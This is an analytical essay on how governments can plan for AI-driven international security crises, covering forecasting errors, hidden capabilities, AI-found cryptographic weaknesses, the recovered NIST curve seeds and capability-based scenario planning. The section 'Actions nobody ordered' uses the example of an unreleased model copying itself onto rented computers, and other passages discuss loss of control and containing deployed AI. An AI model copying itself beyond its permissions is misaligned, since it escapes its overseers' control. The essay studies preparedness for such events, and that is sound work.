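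Part of the error came from people extending an exponential trend as if it were linear. If a score doubles every six months, it goes from 2% to 4% in the first six months and reaches 32% after two years. Someone who sees the first two-point rise and expects the same rise every six months would predict only 10%. Todd admits to not fully appreciating this, and to doubting in early 2025 that the previous year's faster progress would last.

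Not every group of forecasters was too cautious. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%; the actual result was 40.7%. The survey's forecasts for software engineering and computer use were also fairly accurate. Its one large miss matters to analysts of crises because it was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the median forecast was 20 points too low.

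It is better to tie events in a scenario to conditions instead of dates, and then check whether the plan still works if a condition arrives in half the expected time, than to bring every date forward, because *AI 2027* predicted events too early. Suppose a defence takes three years to build and the threat seems five years away. There appear to be two years to spare, but if the threat arrives in half the time, the defence will be six months late even if work starts today.

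Pruet and colleagues think the exact date when far more capable AI arrives matters less than people suppose. They write that much of the argument is now about whether it is two years away or ten, and that security institutions change too slowly to be ready in either case. This is convincing for a submarine programme but less so for a software update, which a navy could put off for several years without harm if the threat were ten years away.

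A scenario should also set the pace of social change separately from the pace of AI progress. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and they were right. An analyst who assumes faster AI progress should not automatically assume that armed forces will absorb the technology faster.

### Inventions nobody has made

Scenario writers cannot fully describe a future invention, because doing so would amount to inventing it. Pruet and colleagues note that the gene-editing tool CRISPR, the quantum algorithms for breaking encryption and generative AI all came as surprises. Writers can still ask what physics would allow, how much equipment an invention would take and how long people would need to test it.

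Magnetic sensors, for example, detect submarines by the slight disturbance a steel hull makes in the Earth's magnetic field. At a distance, this disturbance weakens with the cube of the range, so a sensor 1,000 times more sensitive would detect the same hull only 10 times further away, even if background noise caused no trouble. If that improvement raised the range from 1 km to 10 km, each sensor would cover about 314 square km, and a patrol area of 10 million square km would need at least 32,000 of them. Factories making 5,000 a year would take more than six years to produce that many.

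These invented figures turn "AI makes the oceans transparent" into claims that an engineer can dispute. They also help identify things a rival could look for, such as sensor factories and the ships that lay sensors on the seabed. They do not show that submarines are safe, because an attacker might use aircraft, watch only the exits from a port, or detect something other than magnetism.

Most of these limits do not apply to software. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported two attacks found with the model Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The other works on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affects systems in use, but an attack that did would not require a factory or sea trials.

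An analyst could not have specified those attacks in advance, but could have asked what would happen if a cipher failed. The answer depends on which military messages use the cipher, whether commanders have another way to communicate and how long a replacement would take. Replacement can be slow. A quantum algorithm that threatens common encryption appeared in 1994, but the American standards agency did not announce a competition for replacements until 2015.

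The same approach works for strategy. In 2016 a spectator could expect AlphaGo, an AI that played the board game Go, to beat a human champion even though the spectator couldn't predict its moves. Similarly, an analyst writing a scenario can specify that one side's plan leaves the other's fleet out of position without working out the plan itself. Physics still sets some limits. A fleet moving at 30 knots covers 720 nautical miles in a day, no matter how good its orders are. Nobody knows of a similar limit on how well an AI could deceive or persuade, so an analyst should label any assumption about that as an open question.

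### Hidden capability

A model may fail a test only because the testers stopped too soon. Some tasks need more computing power while the model reasons, and others need persistence from the user. *28th July 2026* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the prompts that Anthropic's researchers used in their work on HAWK and AES. One includes the complaint that "the models tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try". A tester who accepted the first refusal would have recorded that the model could not do the task.

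Suppose a model succeeds at a task in 1% of attempts. Ten attempts have about a 10% chance of producing at least one success, but 300 attempts have about a 95% chance. A state that can run 10,000 attempts and recognise a success has the capability for practical purposes, even if a laboratory's short test found no successes.

Published models are also not the best that exist. *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (2026) notes that Mythos was still unreleased when Anthropic announced the model's findings. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*, each attack cost roughly $100,000 at the price customers pay for the model, and people mostly managed the project, wrote simple prompts and checked the results. Satellite photographs that show a new data centre can't identify a job of that size running inside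 it.

Secrecy about capabilities also encourages rumours. *The Anthropic "Breakthrough" Cryptanalytic Nothingburger* (Gagliardoni, 2026) describes two weeks in late 2026 when people claimed that AI laboratories were concealing an attack against the most widely used encryption. Anthropic then announced new quantum algorithms for certain mathematical problems, which Gagliardoni, a cryptographer, considers unimportant. One critic's opinion doesn't settle how much the result matters. But outsiders could not check the rumours while they spread, and a government that heard them during a crisis would have had the same difficulty.

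An analyst can treat published results as the minimum a rival can do and write two versions of a scenario, one in which the rival's best system is no better than the public ones and one in which it is a year ahead. A policy that works only in the first version depends on a fact that the government probably cannot confirm. The analyst can also ask what each side believes about the other's hidden systems, since a false belief that the other side is ahead can cause as much alarm as a real lead.

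### How long secrets last

Pruet and colleagues ask whether AI will shorten the time governments can keep secrets. They distinguish social secrets, such as what a cabinet said about its war plans, from technological secrets, or facts about the physical world. A spy may have to steal a social secret, or an AI may infer it from patterns in people's behavior, but a sufficiently capable researcher or AI can rediscover a technological secret independently. The United States protects some information for 50 or 75 years, and some weapon designs indefinitely, so a change in how long secrets last would affect decisions already made.

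A case from October 2026 shows how suddenly an old secret can be uncovered. In 2000 the American standards agency adopted a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects that now protect many internet connections. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the numbers, called seeds, used to generate the curves, but never explained where it got them. Some people suspected a hidden weakness. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts the leading theory, based on an NSA employee's recollection, that the seeds came from a joke phrase about giving two colleagues a raise.

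The recollection was wrong. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026), an Anthropic employee asked an internal model, without hints, how the NSA had made the seeds. The model set the joke phrase aside and guessed that the original program had used an ordinary 1990s random number generator. It compared 34 possible combinations with the published seeds and found a pattern of zeros that had a 1 in 5,810 chance of being a coincidence. It then ran the generator backwards to its starting values, which were computer clock times between May 1997 and April 1998. The search took less than half an hour.

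Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, confirmed the answer by writing a separate program that produced the same seeds. He also explains why the answer makes a hidden weakness implausible. One suspected method would have required the NSA to choose from about 2⁷⁰ possible seeds. Even on generous assumptions, picking a time in 1997 or 1998 gave it only about 2³⁰, a trillion times too few. Some details remain unexplained, including why the NSA published only about half of the valid seeds its program would have found.

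This case generalises to secrets with three features. First, the seeds had been public for 26 years, so the model could examine exactly what the secret method had produced without breaking into anything. Second, the method was simple, and its starting value had to be one of the roughly 63 million seconds in those two years. Third, the model could confirm a correct guess by checking that it reproduced the seeds. The rumours about encryption ended in a similar way. Some cryptographers posted a hash, a code computed from the title of the secret paper, to prove that they knew the title. Others found it within minutes by trying likely titles until one gave the same code.

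A cabinet's war plan leaves no such product in public against which to check a plausible reconstruction. A submarine's patrol route is an intermediate case, because its departures and supply orders may leave only an inexact pattern. The seeds are therefore good evidence that AI can recover secrets from precise public traces, but weak evidence that it can infer a rival's intentions. They also show that the time a secret has survived is a poor guide to how much longer it will last, since this one lasted 29 years and was then recovered in half an hour.

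For a crisis scenario, an analyst can list the secrets each side relies on and ask what would happen if one came out at the worst possible time. Revealing where missiles are could be dangerous. Exposure could also calm a crisis, as the truth about the seeds weakened a suspicion. Encrypted messages need particular care because a rival can store them now and read them years later.

### Actions nobody ordered

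An AI system can take a harmful action that nobody intended. Several systems can also cause unintended harm together even when each works as its designers wanted, for instance if two states' automated defences keep responding to each other. Testing can't cover every combination, because there are too many (10 systems form 45 pairs and 100 form 4,950, before counting larger groups) and because rivals will not lend each other their military systems to test.

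A writer can start with the effect and leave the cause unspecified. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented computers. A government can ask who would notice, which agency would be responsible and what legal powers it would need to stop the model, without knowing why the model copied itself. In a confrontation between states, someone would also have to tell the rival that the action was unintended and offer some evidence. No model in Payne's simulated crises did this after an accident, so a plan should name the person responsible for doing it.

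### What laboratories could measure

Pruet and colleagues list 12 technical uncertainties about AI and international security under three headings: deterrence and the use of force, the resources behind national power, and governments' understanding of their rivals. Laboratory experiments could narrow many of these uncertainties but not eliminate them. The table gives a possible test for five of them.

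| Uncertainty | A test that could narrow it | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI speed up militarily useful science? | Compare research teams with and without AI | What there is to discover |
| Can AI infer protected information from public information? | Ask models to recover old secrets that governments have since released | Which current secrets a rival has already worked out |
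| Will AI shorten decision cycles? | Time staff in exercises and count their mistakes | How a leader will use the time saved |
| Will computing become decisive for national power? | Measure the cost and output of each country's computers | How well rivals will use theirs |
| Can AI forecast behaviour? | Score predictions of decisions that people have yet to make | A choice that a leader makes by tossing a coin |

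The test on old secrets would need a model trained only on text from before the secrets were released, since otherwise it might repeat answers from its training data. Pruet and colleagues add that studying existing models alone gives too little warning, so laboratories would also have to estimate what the next models will do.

Two proposed measures describe a country's computing. National Inference Compute is the rate at which a country can keep producing AI output of a given quality. Compute Mobilization Latency is how long it takes for computing capacity to become available after a government decides to use it for a national purpose.

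The second measure could matter more in a short crisis. Suppose state A can supply 10 units of computing a day but takes 30 days to redirect it from private companies, while state B can supply 2 units a day after only 2 days. If the crisis lasted 12 days, as the Cuban missile crisis did from Kennedy's first meeting to Khrushchev's agreement, B would have used 20 units by the end and A none. A's total would catch up on day 37. A would have seemed five times stronger throughout to anyone who only counted each state's chips.

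Neither measure shows whether the output is useful. An army that cannot connect AI to its own data will gain little from redirecting a data centre. Publishing the figures could also lead a rival to see a very short mobilisation time as preparation for war.

### Planning without agreed probabilities

Even with better measurements, experts would still disagree about the chance of a breakthrough and about which model to use to calculate it, a situation known as deep uncertainty. Waiting for agreement has risks. Pruet and colleagues warn that expensive preparations seem premature while nobody knows what AI will do, and that the resulting inaction may have created a period of "false stability".

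Governments often rank dangers by likelihood and harm, then prepare for those at the top. Mengesha and colleagues use British pandemic planning to show how this can fail. The UK correctly identified a pandemic as a major danger, with an influenza pandemic at the top of its risk register from 2008 to 2020. But its preparations did not allow for people spreading a disease without symptoms, which was central to COVID-19. A later review recommended planning for a wider range of scenarios.

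That history is good evidence against relying on one detailed version of a threat. It doesn't prove that a wider set of scenarios would have prepared Britain better, since officials might have left spread without symptoms out of all of them. Even with a wide set, planners need a method for deciding what to include.

Mengesha and colleagues choose their scenarios by rule. They take four classes of threat: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-enabled biological threats and AI-enabled cyberattacks. Each class has three axes, each with two positions. For cyberattacks, the axes are whether someone intends the outcome, whether few or many actors have the capability, and whether the AI acts alone or a person approves its actions. Each class therefore has eight combinations, with one scenario for each. When several scenarios fit a combination, they prefer more severe ones.

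Eight scenarios in each of four classes would make 32, but the paper refers to 28 in one place and 29 in another. Having the same number of scenarios in each class still reduces a common bias. Twelve of the 15 scenarios that once guided American emergency planning involved terrorism, which tilted the resulting list of needs towards it.

The next step is to list what a government might have to do. Mengesha and colleagues describe each government capability as an action and a target, such as containing a deployed AI system, and they list 65. For each capability in each scenario, raters answer three yes-or-no questions:

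- Does the scenario create a need for it?
- Could a competent government put it together in time without preparing?
- Would the response fail without it?

They then rate its effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales, and never ask about likelihood. A government can apply different decision rules to the same ratings, depending on what it cares about most.

| Decision rule | A scenario counts in a capability's favour if the capability |
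|---|---|
| No-regret | Helps at least partly, without severe side effects |
| Decisive-only | Changes the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
| Do-no-harm | Helps at least partly, and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | Helps at least partly, and nothing can replace it |
| Worst-case | Helps at least partly, nothing can replace it, and the scenario threatens human existence |

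### What the pilot found

In the pilot, the researchers themselves rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and they say they do not hold strongly to the results. A full exercise would pair all 65 capabilities with 28 scenarios. That makes 1,820 pairs with up to five ratings each, so one rater could have to make 9,100 judgements.

In most cases, governments could not have improvised the capability in time. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under every rule except the decisive-only rule. Mobilising institutions met that standard in 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed AI system met it in 32%, the highest share. Coordination seems to help a little in almost every scenario, while containment seems to help in fewer scenarios but by much more.

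Mengesha and colleagues suggest that, if the ranking holds up, a government could act before it agrees on how much risk to accept. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because four of the five rules count any capability that helps at least partly and so were likely to produce similar rankings. The only rule with a higher standard of effectiveness produced a different ranking.

The loss-of-control scenarios were more worrying because some required up to 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitute for any of them. A government with only 11 of those 12 might get almost no benefit, so funding each capability a little could be worse than completing one set.

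The method has other limits, most of which are stated in the paper. Giving every scenario equal weight avoids forecasting, but the choice of scenarios then determines how much weight each kind of future gets. The ratings cover what a government would need, not what it already has. Every scenario is compatible with at least two of GO-Science's five futures, though most fit best with the one in which progress is fastest.

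None of the four classes is a crisis between states, so a defence ministry would have to add one. It might vary whether the AI capability is real or only feared, whether the first harmful act is deliberate or accidental, and whether the threatened side's nuclear forces would survive an attack, which gives eight combinations. A direct line between leaders could help in the six where the act is accidental or the capability is only feared. Moving missiles to safer positions would help mainly in the four where the forces would not otherwise survive, and the rival might mistake the move for preparation to attack.

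### Warning signs agreed in advance

Mengesha and colleagues deliberately don't say when a government should pay for the measures listed as useful. They do want governments to revisit the scenarios at "pre-agreed signposts", observations that officials have agreed in advance will reopen the plan. Without signposts, a plan becomes outdated. The American emergency scenarios, for example, dated from the mid-2000s and kept shaping the list of needs long after the threats had changed.

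Warning signs should be agreed early because people dispute a threshold once crossing it has serious consequences. A usable warning sign must specify what to observe, what number counts as the threshold, who watches for it and what action follows. For example, a navy might decide that if its own trials detect a quiet submarine at five times the present range, the chief scientist will tell the defence minister within a week and design work on another kind of nuclear force will begin within two months.

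The sign also has to come early enough. Suppose it normally appears 24 months before a rival could use the new technology, and the countermeasure takes 18 months, so the government has six months to spare. If AI halves the interval to 12 months, the countermeasure arrives six months late. Todd's results are a reason to choose earlier signs, even though these will produce more false alarms.

A rival's discoveries may give no outward sign. A government can partly compensate by watching its own laboratories, since a discovery they can make cheaply may also be within a rival's reach. It should plan in advance to respond to such discoveries with protective steps, such as design work or moving data to a safer site, so that a false alarm wastes only some money. If the planned response were a strike on the rival's data centres, a false alarm could start a war.

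### Riding out the race

Frelinger and Mueller start from the aim of avoiding disaster however AI develops, instead of from a set of scenarios. Their AGI Rideout strategy draws on developments that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry. A state that can ride out a nuclear attack does not have to launch its missiles on the first warning, because enough of them will survive. Frelinger and Mueller apply the same idea to AI in their plan for a tougher AI industry and better defences.

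Spare data centres would be useful whether AGI came in 2027 or 2040, and whether a cyberattack on American AI was deliberate or accidental. Leaders who did not fear losing everything at once would also have more time to find out whether an attack was deliberate.

The strategy still assumes that defences will improve fast enough to meet weapons nobody can describe yet, and that a state can survive being second to AGI. If the first state to reach AGI gained an overwhelming and lasting advantage, intact data centres might not be enough. Frelinger and Mueller see the expectation of such an advantage as dangerous in itself, because it drives an all-out race. Fearon's doubts about a disarming strike support them, at least for states that keep their nuclear weapons.

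### Cost and vagueness

Preparing for everything could cost too much or achieve very little. Mengesha and colleagues accept that their method will produce a list of needs far beyond any realistic budget. Pruet and colleagues also warn that a country could weaken itself by investing too heavily in the wrong path. A measure vague enough to fit every future, such as "improve coordination", may achieve little because it commits nobody to anything.

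The best reply to concerns about cost is that a robust plan need not buy every protection in full. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state that had done nothing would lose 100 if a rival's AI exposed its submarines. A full replacement programme would cost 40 now and prevent the loss. Alternatively, the state could spend 5 on design work and start a faster programme for 45 only if a warning sign appeared.

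| Choice | Total cost if submarines stay hidden | Total cost if AI exposes them |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 |
| Replace them now | 40 | 40 |
| Design now, build after a warning | 5 | 50 |

Design work has the lowest expected loss when the chance of exposure is between about 9% and 78%. Two experts who put the chance at 10% and 75% can therefore support the same decision. Below 9%, doing nothing has a lower expected loss, so the reply doesn't justify precautions against every imaginable danger.

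The result also depends on the sign appearing in time. If it has only an even chance of doing so, the range shrinks to between about 18% and 48%, and the two experts no longer agree. Spending on detecting the sign could then be worth more than spending on the submarines.

Some precautions may be worth taking even if the worst never happens. Writing for RAND in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that damaging AI accidents may become normal, and that small differences in resilience could then grow into decisive competitive advantages. Jackson also treats resilience as a hedge against several uncertainties at once. The argument is based on scenarios rather than measured benefits, and it applies better to backup systems that companies would use every year than to a weapon kept for one kind of war.

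Vagueness is easier to fix. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving one institution the lead for each class of crisis and checking which contacts with AI companies and allied governments already exist. Both steps require few resources, and officials can test them. An exercise could begin with an unexplained AI failure at two in the morning and record how long the responsible official takes to reach someone with the authority to shut the system down.
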